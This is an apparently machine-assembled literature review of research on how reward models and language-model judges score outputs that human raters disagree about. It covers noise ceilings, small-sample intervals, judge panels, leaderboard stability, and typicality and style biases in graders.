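| Single-rater reliability | Reliability of the 25-person average | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

If a grader's correlation with the whole population's average were 0.45, it would appear as 0.39 in the first case and 0.26 in the second.

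Reliability is probably lower among contested answers, because people's ratings of each answer vary more while the answers' averages vary less. Researchers with 25 ratings per answer can estimate how much lower by splitting the raters at random into two groups, correlating the groups' averages on the contested answers alone, and using the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate the ceiling for all 25. The range-restriction estimate above used observed averages, which already contain this noise, so adding a full correction for noise would be wrong.

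Noise can't explain everything, however, because it sets the same ceiling for every grader on the same pairs. The perplexity scores from Tulu 3 70B reached a correlation of 0.32 on the 325 closest votes, so the ceiling there is probably at least that high, and the Skywork reward model's 0.02 is far below it. On all 500 pairs, the same perplexity scores reached 0.46, while five of the six reward models that Jiang and colleagues tested were at 0.25 or lower. Tulu 3 70B had the highest correlation of 56 language models, so its figures may be slightly too high, but most of the others were also well ahead of those five reward models. This comparison seems to be much stronger evidence of a fault in the reward models than the drop on contested answers is.

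### Some of the subsets are very small

Correlations from a few dozen answers are also imprecise. On 30 answers, a correlation near zero has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.36. A grader with a measured correlation of 0.05 on those answers could have a true correlation anywhere from −0.32 to 0.40, so it may not have dropped from 0.40 at all.

Some of the contested subsets are that small. For single answers, Jiang and colleagues used the highest-entropy 2% to 16% of their 750 answers.

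| Subset | Size | 95% interval around a correlation of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Most contested 2% of answers | 15 | ±0.51 |
| Most contested 4% of answers | 30 | ±0.36 |
| Most contested 16% of answers | 120 | ±0.18 |
| Closest 60% of pairs | 300 | ±0.11 |
| Closest 95% of pairs | 475 | ±0.09 |

The results for pairs don't have this problem, since even the smallest subset contains 300 pairs. But the disagreement measure guarantees a narrower range for these results.

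These intervals treat every answer as independent, which is optimistic. The 750 answers respond to only 50 prompts, so a few odd prompts could dominate a small subset. The subsets also overlap (for example, the most contested 4% of answers includes the most contested 2%), so a steady decline across them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were separate.

Finding the drop in dozens of models adds little evidence that the graders are at fault, because all the models scored the same answers and Jiang and colleagues compared them with the same human averages. If the 25 raters happened to overrate a few of the 15 most contested answers, that would affect every model's correlation.

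### Equal ratings, unequal scores

Jiang and colleagues were mainly worried about training. They argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally on average, so training favors one answer for no good reason. This could happen even if the drop in correlation is entirely mechanical. If people rate the river and the weaver 3.2 on average and a reward model gives them 2.0 and −1.0, training will push a language model toward rivers.

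We can't tell from a correlation whether this happens, because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose ten metaphors have the same true average. One grader scores them all within 0.01 of each other, and another spreads them over five points. Both will have a correlation of about zero with the human averages, but only the second rates some metaphors as much better than others.

Researchers could test this directly by taking pairs of answers to the same prompt that people rated about equally and measuring the average gap between the grader's two scores. They would then measure the average gap for pairs in which people clearly preferred one answer. If the first gap is nearly as large as the second, the grader is treating a matter of taste as a difference in quality. Dividing the first gap by the second would also let researchers compare reward models that use different scales.

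Zhang and colleagues' HelpSteer2 results come close to this test. Their reward model's average score gap between two responses was 85% as large on strongly split pairs as on agreed pairs. Range restriction can't produce this result because it doesn't rely on a correlation, so it is better evidence that graders mishandle disagreement. The measurement is still imperfect, because a strongly split pair can have a favorite.

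Finding pairs that people like equally also takes many ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference between two 25-person averages has a margin of error of about two-thirds of a point. For some pairs with identical averages in the sample, the wider population will therefore prefer one item, and a grader that scores the two differently may be right.

### Judges make mistakes when people agree

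Elangovan and colleagues instead looked at how well judges do when people agree. In one of their datasets, MNLI, five people labeled each item according to whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, labeled each item 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common label with the most common human label. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the "matched" half of the dataset.

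| Human labels | Share of items | People with each other | Judge with human majority | Judge with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| All five agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.93 |

Over all items, the judge seems to match the majority slightly better than people match each other. Elangovan and colleagues call this an illusion because the judge's lead comes entirely from the items on which people disagreed. In their simulation, even random labels seem to do fairly well. When two people give different labels, their agreement with each other is zero, so a random third label can't agree with them any less.

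When all five people agreed, the judge's label still differed from theirs on 11% of items, and on 20% in SNLI, a similar dataset. Human disagreement can't explain those errors. They suggest that a judge's faults are easiest to see on uncontested items, whereas the falling correlation on contested items seems to imply almost the opposite.

The comparison with people on the unanimous items isn't entirely fair to the judge, though. People's alpha there is 1.00 only because the researchers selected those items for agreement. If each person independently gives the usual label 95% of the time, five people will be unanimous on about 77% of items, but a sixth person would still disagree with them on 5% of those. The comparison on divided items favors the judge, because it compares agreement between two majorities with agreement between individuals, and majorities are less noisy.

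The last column matters more for contested outputs. Elangovan and colleagues used a high-randomness setting so that the judge's labels would vary, but it almost always gave an item the same label, even when people barely agreed on that item. Its consistency was therefore of little use for detecting disagreement among people, and range restriction doesn't explain that. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose, because the consistency would suit a developer who only wants the most likely majority label. The result may also not carry over to judgements of taste, since MNLI tests reading comprehension.

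Results were more mixed on SummEval, in which three experts rated each of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5. With Mistral Large 2 as the judge, the rank correlation with the experts' median rating for coherence was 0.62 on summaries where the experts were unanimous and 0.57 on those where they disagreed most. For relevance, it fell from 0.71 to 0.42, so the size of the drop evidently depends on which quality is being rated.

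The measured agreement also depends on whose ratings the researchers use. For relevance on the most divided summaries, Mistral's correlation with the experts' median rating was 0.42 and Claude 3 Sonnet's was 0.36. When the researchers used one expert's ratings instead, Mistral's correlation fell to 0.19 and Claude 3 Sonnet's fell to 0.22, which put Claude slightly ahead.

Elangovan and colleagues therefore propose an additional measure that doesn't require one correct rating per item. They sort the items into bins by median human rating. Within each bin, they pool the human ratings and, separately, the judge's ratings. They calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, and average it over the bins, weighted by bin size.

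On coherence, Mistral's divergence was 0.30 for the summaries experts disagreed on most and 0.69 for the unanimous ones, so by this measure it did better on the disputed summaries. One reason is that Mistral never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although more than 24% of the summaries had a median of 5. A judge that mostly gives middle ratings will look better on items where people's ratings are spread around the middle.

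Pooling also hides which items are contested. Suppose three people rate one metaphor 1, 3 and 5 and another 3, 3 and 3. If a judge gives 3, 3 and 3 to the first and 1, 3 and 5 to the second, the pooled distributions will be identical and the divergence will be zero, even though the judge has reversed which metaphor is contested. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss differences on individual items. They pool because three ratings are too few to estimate a distribution for each item.

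### When a rater would accept more than one rating

Some of the disagreement between judges and people comes from how researchers ask the question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which a single rater considers several ratings reasonable. For example, a rater may think that a comment is toxic in one sense of the word but not in another. If the form only allows "yes" or "no", the rater has to pick one. A judge that would also accept either answer may pick the other and be marked wrong.

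They propose instead letting each rater select every rating that seems reasonable, and they call this selection a response set. They proved that forced choices alone are not enough to work out people's response sets unless raters have instructions for when several ratings seem right, such as to choose a clearly defined "maybe".

Suppose 40% of people call a comment toxic and 60% say it isn't. If none of the 60% would accept "toxic" as a reasonable rating, only 40% of people would accept it. If half of them would, the total rises to 70%. A moderator who removes comments when most people would accept "toxic" as a reasonable rating would keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the forced-choice data would be the same in both.

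Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They chose one judge using the standard forced-choice measures and another using response sets, then compared how the two performed in practical uses such as filtering content. The judge chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse. In a preprint version with eight judges, Mistral Small matched people's filtering decisions best on a toxicity task but ranked seventh on forced-choice agreement.

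These results depend on an assumption about how often people find more than one rating reasonable. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated human response sets, varying how often someone who did not choose a rating would also have accepted it. They took the range of values from the judges, which differed widely. For the fluency of summaries, the values ran from 10% to 53%. If people rarely find two ratings reasonable, the 31% figure overstates the harm done by the standard measures.

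When researchers can't write clearer instructions, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking for response sets, in which people give every rating they would accept. For each possible rating, they compare the share of people who would accept it with the share of the judge's samples that do, then average the squared differences. Collecting both response sets and forced-choice ratings for just 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. They also criticize the Jensen-Shannon measure that Elangovan and colleagues proposed, because it still relies on forced choices.

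### Fairer tests

An individual human rater is a better baseline for the grader than a perfect correlation. Researchers remove one of the 25 raters, average the other 24, and correlate both the removed person's ratings and the grader's scores with that average. They repeat this for every rater. Range restriction and noise in the average affect the person and the grader alike, so if only the grader's correlation is lower on contested answers, the grader is probably at fault.

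The baseline may be lower than people expect. With the made-up reliability of 0.10, a left-out person would correlate at about 0.27 with the other 24. With a reliability of 0.02, that correlation would be 0.08. A grader that correlates at 0.20 would do worse than a typical person in the first case and better in the second.

The average should exclude the person being compared with it. If all 25 people rated at random, each person's ratings would still correlate at about 0.20 with an average that included them. With three raters, the correlation would be 0.58.

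Beating a left-out human is still a fairly low standard. Averaging people's scores removes some of their errors, but Elangovan and colleagues point out that a grader's errors are systematic, so collecting more of its scores won't remove them.

Researchers can also calculate a separate correlation between the grader's scores and each person's ratings. If a grader's correlation with the average rating is near zero, these individual correlations would show whether it predicts nobody's taste or fits some people well and others badly, provided that each person has rated enough answers. With 50 answers per person, the margin of error for each correlation is still about 0.28, so it makes more sense to look at the whole range of correlations than at any one of them.

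The remaining option is to score the grader against the full distribution of human labels. When only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues found that Kullback-Leibler divergence often works best, as long as the human distribution is treated as the truth and the judge's as the prediction. If 60% of people prefer the river and 40% the weaver, a judge that gives the weaver a 40% chance scores a perfect 0 bits. A judge that gives it 20% scores 0.15 bits, and one that gives it 1% scores 1.70. A judge is thus penalized heavily for almost ruling out an opinion that many people hold, even when it picks the majority's favorite.

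This also needs a human baseline, because a sample of 25 people won't match the population's distribution exactly. Researchers could use half of the raters to predict the other half's labels and see whether the grader does better. They would have to give every label a small minimum probability, because the penalty is infinite if a prediction gives zero probability to a label that somebody chose. Three ratings per item are too few for this test, but 25 are enough to attempt it, including with graders trained to predict the distribution directly.

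## How language-model judges score and rank outputs that divide readers

Short stories are a good test of how judges handle divided readers, because two competent stories can appeal to very different people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people read 60 pairs of roughly 500-word stories, and a language-model judge scored the same stories. Both stories in a pair answered the same prompt, such as "Hide something from your reader until the very end". One came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other from a model without that training. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and the other twenty compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

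The researchers picked the readers, undergraduates in English and psychology, from 70 applicants. The readers didn't know which model had written which story, and they had to choose one from each pair and couldn't call a tie. Any two readers preferred the same story 51.9% of the time, barely above the 50% or so expected by chance. They also judged five qualities, including empathy and engagement, and alpha averaged 0.070 across all six questions.

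One prompt was about a minor god and the girl who visits his shrine every year until she is old. Readers split 4–3 on one pair of stories written for it. One reader in the majority found the winning story more engaging because it was straightforward about the stages of life. Another reader preferred the losing story because it went deeper into the god's character.

Some of the seven readers probably did prefer one kind of story, because their choices varied more than chance alone would explain. One reader chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. If every reader had had a 55.2% chance of choosing it, which was the group's average, about 95% of readers would fall between 43% and 68%. The researchers also found that readers gave the five qualities different weights when they picked an overall favorite. That is weaker evidence, because readers who have already picked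 a favorite may rate it higher on the other questions too, and nobody judged the same pair twice.

The judge's scores showed almost none of this variety. The reasoning model's story scored higher in 59 of the 60 pairs, or 98.3%.

### What the 98.3% means

The 98.3% figure can't be compared directly with the 55.2% of human votes that went to the reasoning models, because it is a share of pairs, not votes. If 60% of readers preferred GPT-5's story in every pair, a judge that perfectly predicted the more popular story would choose GPT-5 in 100% of pairs.

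| Pairs | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge scored it higher | Judge's average score gap (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning) vs GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) vs GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 vs DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% | 0.21 |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% | 0.41 |

Something like this may have happened with GPT-5. In both sets of GPT pairs, the researchers' statistical model estimated that readers' overall preference didn't vary from pair to pair, as if they leaned toward GPT-5 equally each time. GPT-4o won the majority vote on some pairs, but with seven voters that will happen by chance. If every reader has a 60% chance of choosing GPT-5, GPT-4o will still win the majority on about 29% of pairs. However, an estimate of zero variation from 20 pairs is very uncertain, and the lean toward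 GPT-5 is also uncertain because the 95% intervals for both sets include 50%.

In the 20 DeepSeek pairs, readers leaned toward V3, but the judge scored R1 higher in 19. The judge matched the readers' majority in only 30% of these pairs, so the majority favored V3 in either 13 or 15 of them. Random guessing would match the majority this rarely or less about 6% of the time, so the disagreement is probably real, but not certainly. Across all pairs and questions, the judge matched the majority 64.9% of the time on average.

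The researchers' scoring method also pushed the result toward unanimity. The judge rated each story separately on the five qualities, and the story with the higher average won, however small the lead. In one DeepSeek pair, all seven readers preferred V3's story, but the judge scored R1's higher by 0.12 points, which counted as much as a lead of a full point. On a single quality, the reasoning model's story came out ahead 89.2% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Averaging the five qualities removed some of the noise and made the judge's preference for the reasoning model's stories more consistent.

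An average gap of 0.41 points is still a fairly clear preference, because judges use little of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate answers one at a time, and the scores bunched near the top. In about half of the pairs, Llama 3 70B, scoring on a five-point scale, gave a higher score to the answer that GPT-4 preferred. In most of the others, it gave both answers the same score.

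The size of the judge's score gap was also a poor guide to how divided readers were. In one GPT-5 story, a house addresses the person who grew up in it. GPT-4o's story for the same prompt is about a girl mourning her brother. Five of the seven readers preferred the girl's story, and all seven found it more empathetic. The judge gave the house's story a perfect 5 on four of the five qualities, including empathy, and an overall lead of 0.47. It gave the reasoning model's story smaller leads, 0.44 and 0.28, on the two pairs where every reader preferred that story. The researchers picked the house story as an extreme case, so it can't establish a pattern, but it shows that developers can't assume a lead of 0.47 means readers agree.

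The researchers had first validated this judge on an older set of 97 stories. They set aside a fifth as examples for the judge's prompt, and on the rest its scores had a rank correlation of 0.644 with average human ratings. They call that figure optimistic because they used the same stories to decide which model should score each quality. The older set also ranged from stories by people to the output of weak models from 2023, so its stories differed much more in quality than those in the newer comparisons, whose narrow range lowers correlations. The newer human averages are also noisier. The average of five readers had a reliability of 0.60 on the old set and about 0.27 on the new one.

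This judge would still pass the test that Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4. It nearly always chose the reasoning model, so it must have matched individual readers' choices about 55% of the time, slightly more often than readers matched each other. A judge that always chose the reasoning model without reading either story would have done just as well. But the judge matched one reader about 80% of the time and another about 37%.

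### Two groups of raters and one ranking

A judge that gets many individual pairs wrong may still rank models correctly, because a ranking depends on averages over many pairs. The preprint *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined this by changing the human raters. It used MultiPref, which compares answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. The experts disagreed with each other on about half of the comparisons, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other.

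The experts and the crowd workers named opposite winners on 9.2% of those comparisons, but when Jha ranked the six models by each group's labels, the two rankings were identical. For MT-Bench, its authors and outside experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons, and the ranking of six models was again the same with either group's labels.

Without a further check, the 9.2% is better evidence that labels from two people are unstable than that experts and crowd workers want different things from an answer. Two pairs of people from the same group would sometimes contradict each other too. If 82% of all raters preferred the same answer in every comparison, two randomly chosen pairs, each in agreement, would pick opposite answers about 9% of the time. Jha could test this explanation by shuffling the four raters within each comparison, so that expertise no longer determined the pairs,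 and counting the contradictions again.

Errors on individual comparisons cancel in a ranking when they don't favor any particular model. Each model appears in roughly 3,500 MultiPref comparisons. Jha ranked the models using all of them, with a rule for settling the many comparisons on which two raters disagreed. Under that rule, the experts' labels and the crowd's produced different winners in 29.8% of comparisons. If each difference were as likely to help a model as to hurt it, a typical model's win rate would change by only about one percentage point.

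The actual changes ranged from −2.1 to +2.8 points. Their standard deviation was 1.9, about twice what random changes would produce, so the two groups probably lean slightly toward different models. Adding comparisons to a benchmark reduces random errors but not a lean toward one model.

The ranking also held under three other ways of handling split votes. A fifth rule, which Jha tried only as a hypothetical, changed the ranks of four of the six models. It decided every split between the two answers in favor of the one in the first position, although raters overall chose the second answer 1.78 times as often as the first.

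### When the errors stop canceling

Two neighboring models swap places only if the lower one's win rate rises relative to the higher one's by more than the gap between them. Jha estimated that this relative change has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Models 4.3 points apart then have about a 5% chance of swapping, and models 0.8 points apart have a 38% chance. Adding models to a leaderboard narrows the gaps between neighbors, so a swap somewhere becomes more likely.

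| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbors | Chance that at least one model is displaced |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |
| 50 | 0.4 points | about 1 |

These estimates assume that changing the raters affects each model independently, that these effects follow a bell curve, and that the models are evenly spaced over the 20-point range of the original six. Jha considers the estimates lower bounds because models on real leaderboards cluster more tightly.

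As a check, Jha repeatedly resampled the real comparisons and found that at least one of the six models changed position in 28.2% of the samples, almost exactly what the formula gives for six models. But that match depends on the formula's assumption of five gaps of 4.0 points, whereas the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5. With the real gaps, the formula gives a chance of roughly 60%, because one pair of models alone accounts for 38%. The two methods therefore give different results for the only leaderboard where Jha could compare them, so the 0.86 for ten models is a rough guide at best.

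Ranking a model in the wrong place isn't always a serious problem. If 50 models are 0.4 points apart, someone who picks the eighth best instead of the seventh loses almost nothing. An error matters more for first place, which developers advertise.

A judge's consistent bias can distort a ranking more than close scores between models can. On the DeepSeek stories, the judge would rank R1 above V3, while readers would narrowly favor V3. Collecting thousands more stories would only make the judge's ranking look more certain. Similarly, if a judge marks down clarifying questions, a model that often asks them will rank lower however many prompts the benchmark contains.

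Jha also tested whether judges agree more with one group of raters than another. Three open-weight judges, two Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models, each rated 2,500 MultiPref comparisons with the two responses shown in both orders. All three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
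| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

The table covers only the comparisons on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. In Jha's planned main analysis, which covered all 2,500 comparisons, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three confidence intervals touched zero. The lean therefore seems real but small.

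The cause of this difference is unclear. Jha first suspected that the experts' labels were noisier, but that should have produced the largest difference in the most consistent judge, which instead had the smallest. Another possible cause, which Jha didn't test, is that developers trained these judges mostly on crowd workers' preferences.

The format of the judge's output mattered far more than the choice of raters. Jha had one judge rate 500 comparisons twice with the same prompt and settings, first inside a short piece of structured text and then as a bare digit. The two ratings matched only 47.2% of the time, and when the winner changed, it almost always changed in the same direction. Developers who report a judge's agreement with human raters rarely mention the output format and don't always describe the raters.

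### Whether a panel restores the variety

Some developers have several judges vote, partly in the hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel judged 1,000 items from each of the three datasets in ChaosNLI, a collection of reading-comprehension questions each labeled by 100 people.

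For every judge, Kohli listed the items on which it differed from the majority of the 100 people, and then measured how strongly these errors correlated from one judge to another. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of judges counts as the number of fully independent judges whose average would be equally reliable. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated, but as only one if they always make the same errors. On MNLI, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48. Adding judges would barely help, because on MNLI even an unlimited number with the same correlation would count as only 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6 votes.

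Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar errors of any two judges, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. The panel's majority matched the human majority on 72.0% of MNLI items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On SNLI, the panel matched on 77.7% of items and the best judge on 84.2%.

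Even a unanimous panel can be wrong. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, but on about 9% of those, their label differed from the one most people chose. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake.

Kohli counts any departure from the majority label as an error, even a defensible one, such as siding with 49 people against 51. Every judge missed the majority label on 51 MNLI items, 36 of which came from the most contested third of the items. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. A low number of effective votes therefore shows that the judges depart from the majority together, but not that their answers are bad.

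For contested items, it's more useful to compare the spread of the panel's nine votes with the spread of people's votes. Kohli measured the difference with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of vote shares. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The average distance was 0.19 on the least contested third of MNLI items and 0.35 on the most contested third.

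Some of that distance is sampling error. If people split 50:35:15 among the three labels, nine people chosen at random would be, on average, about 0.18 from the full distribution. On the most contested items, the panel was therefore about twice as far from the human distribution as nine people would be. The panel did tend to split on items that also split people (rank correlation 0.30).

Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. So people's errors are also correlated, but considerably less than these judges' errors. Kohli didn't test questions of taste. In a fourth test, on RewardBench, Kohli used pairs of answers and found 1.99 effective votes, but each pair has a correct choice. The short-story study offers similar evidence. Its judge combined five configurations of three models, and each configuration favored the reasoning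 models in 87% to 99% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But three of the five used the same model, so they were unlikely to differ much.

A panel can still help estimate confidence. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that developers with labeled examples should keep even their weak judges. When there are two options, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because a developer who knows its accuracy can reverse its votes. Disagreement among judges can also show where developers should be less confident in the panel's verdict. On JudgeBench, a panel of 38 judges had an average log loss of 0.016 after calibration, compared with 0.019 for the five most accurate judges.

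Those losses are suspiciously low. A loss of 0.016 means giving the correct answer a probability of about 98%, but the same panel picked the correct answer only 73.9% of the time before calibration. Calibration here only rescales the panel's overall score, which shouldn't produce such a large improvement. Perhaps the data always coded the correct answer the same way, so the calibration step could learn it without the judges. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on this result, but it assumes that the judges' errors are independent. It also concerns the probability that an answer is correct, which a panel could estimate perfectly without revealing how many readers prefer the weaver to the river.

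### Asking a judge how divided people are

A judge's verdict doesn't show whether people disagree about an item, and it is only slightly less reliable when they do. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a conversation. When three or four of them gave the same rating, a yes-or-no judge's agreement with the most common rating was 0.80. When only two did, it was 0.755. A more direct way to detect disagreement is to have the judge estimate what share of people would give each answer.

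*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests this question on five datasets: one on hate speech, three on emotions in online posts, and HelpSteer2's ratings of chatbot answers. The researchers gave models the instructions that human annotators had probably seen and asked them to consider why people might disagree. In one version, the model estimated the share of people who would choose a label. In the other, it predicted the most likely label ten times, and the researchers counted how often each label came up.

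Asking for the share tracked human disagreement more closely than repeated sampling did in 95% of matched comparisons. Repeated sampling predicted the majority label better, so a developer who validates a judge only against majority labels could easily choose the worse method for finding contested items.

Even the better method did poorly on chatbot answers. The researchers turned each predicted share *p* into a variance, *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at an even split, and correlated it with the variance of the human labels. The best model's correlation was only 0.23 on HelpSteer2's chatbot answers, compared with 0.46 for the best model on hate-speech posts. Each item had only a handful of annotators, so even a perfect model would score below 1 on both datasets, but models seem better at predicting which posts people will disagree about than which chatbot answers.

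Ni and colleagues also tested 200 contested items from each dataset, on which between a third and a half of annotators had sided with the minority. On HelpSteer2, the best model's estimates of the split were off by 18 percentage points on average, whereas always answering "50%" would never have been off by more than 17. Most models therefore failed to detect the disagreement, or at least badly underestimated how evenly annotators were split.

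Two small models trained on thousands of human labels missed by only 9 and 11 points on the same items. But on a random sample of HelpSteer2, the correlation between their predicted variance and the real variance was almost zero. They had probably learned to give estimates close to 50% for everything, which looks accurate when every test item is contested. On the random sample of hate speech, the better of the two reached a correlation of 0.55, higher than any larger model's. Training on human labels can therefore work when the text contains clues about who will object to it.

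Reasoning models did worse than ordinary chat models on the contested items. Ni and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller versions with chat models built from the same base models, and the reasoning models did better in only 18% of the matched comparisons. Longer reasoning rarely helped. But prompting the chat models to reason step by step improved their estimates in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't appear to be the problem.

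The researchers instead suspect the training, because DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason largely on mathematics and programming problems, which have a single answer that a program can check. They read a sample of 40 items on which the two kinds of model diverged. The reasoning models had usually treated all annotators as applying the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models had accounted for possible differences in people's backgrounds. The comparison covers one family of reasoning models from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But a developer who replaces a chat model with a reasoning model as judge because it scores higher on benchmarks with correct answers would need to check separately whether the new judge is worse at recognizing disagreement.

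## Whether graders mark down unusual but valid outputs

A grader can be unreliable on contested answers without being biased against unusual ones. For example, a developer could have a grader score several hundred pairs of metaphors for time, each with a familiar one, such as the river, and an unusual one, such as the landlord. If readers liked the two metaphors in each pair equally, an unreliable grader would score the familiar one higher about half the time, while a grader that marks down unusual answers would do so much more often. Both would correlate poorly with people's ratings of these metaphors, so the developer couldn't tell from a low correlation whether the grader was unreliable or biased.

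The answers that raters disagree about are also not necessarily the unusual ones. Length causes a lot of disagreement, for example, but long answers are common. And nearly everyone might enjoy a joke that no language model would have written.

The bias would be the more serious fault in training, because it would push every model trained with that grader toward familiar answers. It could start with human raters, if they favor familiar text. It could also come from stylistic biases that reward models learn in training, from judges giving higher scores to text they can easily predict, or from scoring guides that list features unusual answers tend to lack.

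### Raters and familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers favor typical text even when it is no better, and they call this typicality bias. They point to psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily read text to be more truthful. They write the rating of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

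r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's true usefulness, and ε is noise. The middle term measures how typical the answer is, using the probability assigned to it by a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally useful answers gets the higher rating.

The researchers estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then tested whether the answer that was more probable under a base model had the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5, so chance is very unlikely to explain either result.

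The effect is moderate. If α works as a weight in the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer whose log-probability is higher by 1 per token (a word or part of a word) would win 64% of comparisons. Few pairs differ by that much. With a gap of 0.4, about the average in one set of short-story pairs, the more probable answer would win 56%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues think even a small bias could help explain why models lose variety after training.

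The main weakness of this test is that one of two equally correct answers may still be clearer, more complete or better written. Base models also give low probabilities to garbled text, so some of the measured α probably reflects differences in quality rather than a penalty for unusual answers. Separating the two would take an independent rating of quality.

If human raters have a typicality bias, meaning they prefer familiar text, a reward model that learned this preference would correctly reproduce their average rating. To show that a grader marks unusual answers too low, researchers have to show that it scores them lower than people do.

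### Reward models and house styles

Language models have recognizable writing styles, and a reward model might learn to favor some of them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this with five reward models and 4,800 chatbot answers. They had ten language models calculate how probable each answer was. For each language model, they subtracted the median of the other nine models' results to measure how much the answer resembled that model's particular style. They correlated this measure with the rewards.

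| Reward model | Resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B | Resemblance to Llama-2-7B | Resemblance to Gemma-2-9B | Average size, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.25 | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.24 | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.37 | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| DeBERTa | 0.18 | 0.16 | −0.23 | 0.10 |

All five reward models gave higher rewards to answers that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's style, though the average correlations are weak. Fein and colleagues worry that a reward model trained on such data rewards a recognizable style rather than quality. However, the analysis doesn't control for quality, so better writing could explain part of the pattern. Qwen2.5-7B is newer than Llama 2, and text that resembles its output may be better on average.

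These results give little evidence about unusual answers in general, because the subtraction is designed to remove general typicality. If all ten models assigned the landlord metaphor the same low probability, it would score zero for resemblance to each of them. The test can detect only a preference for one model's style over another's, so it would miss a preference for what all models tend to write.

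The same paper has clearer evidence that reward models mark down a valid way of answering. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers and compared them with incorrect answers stated directly. The hedge lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On grade-school math, one of the strongest models, Skywork Llama 8B, scored the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5% of the time. Some penalty for needless hedging is reasonable, but it shouldn't be large enough for a wrong answer to score higher than a correct one. Hedged answers aren't especially unusual, though, so this too only partly tests whether graders mark down unusual answers.

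### Common habits that graders over-reward

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared graders with people on five traits of language-model writing: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness. To isolate each trait, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the trait, then rewrite that version to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites, and ideally they differed only in that trait.

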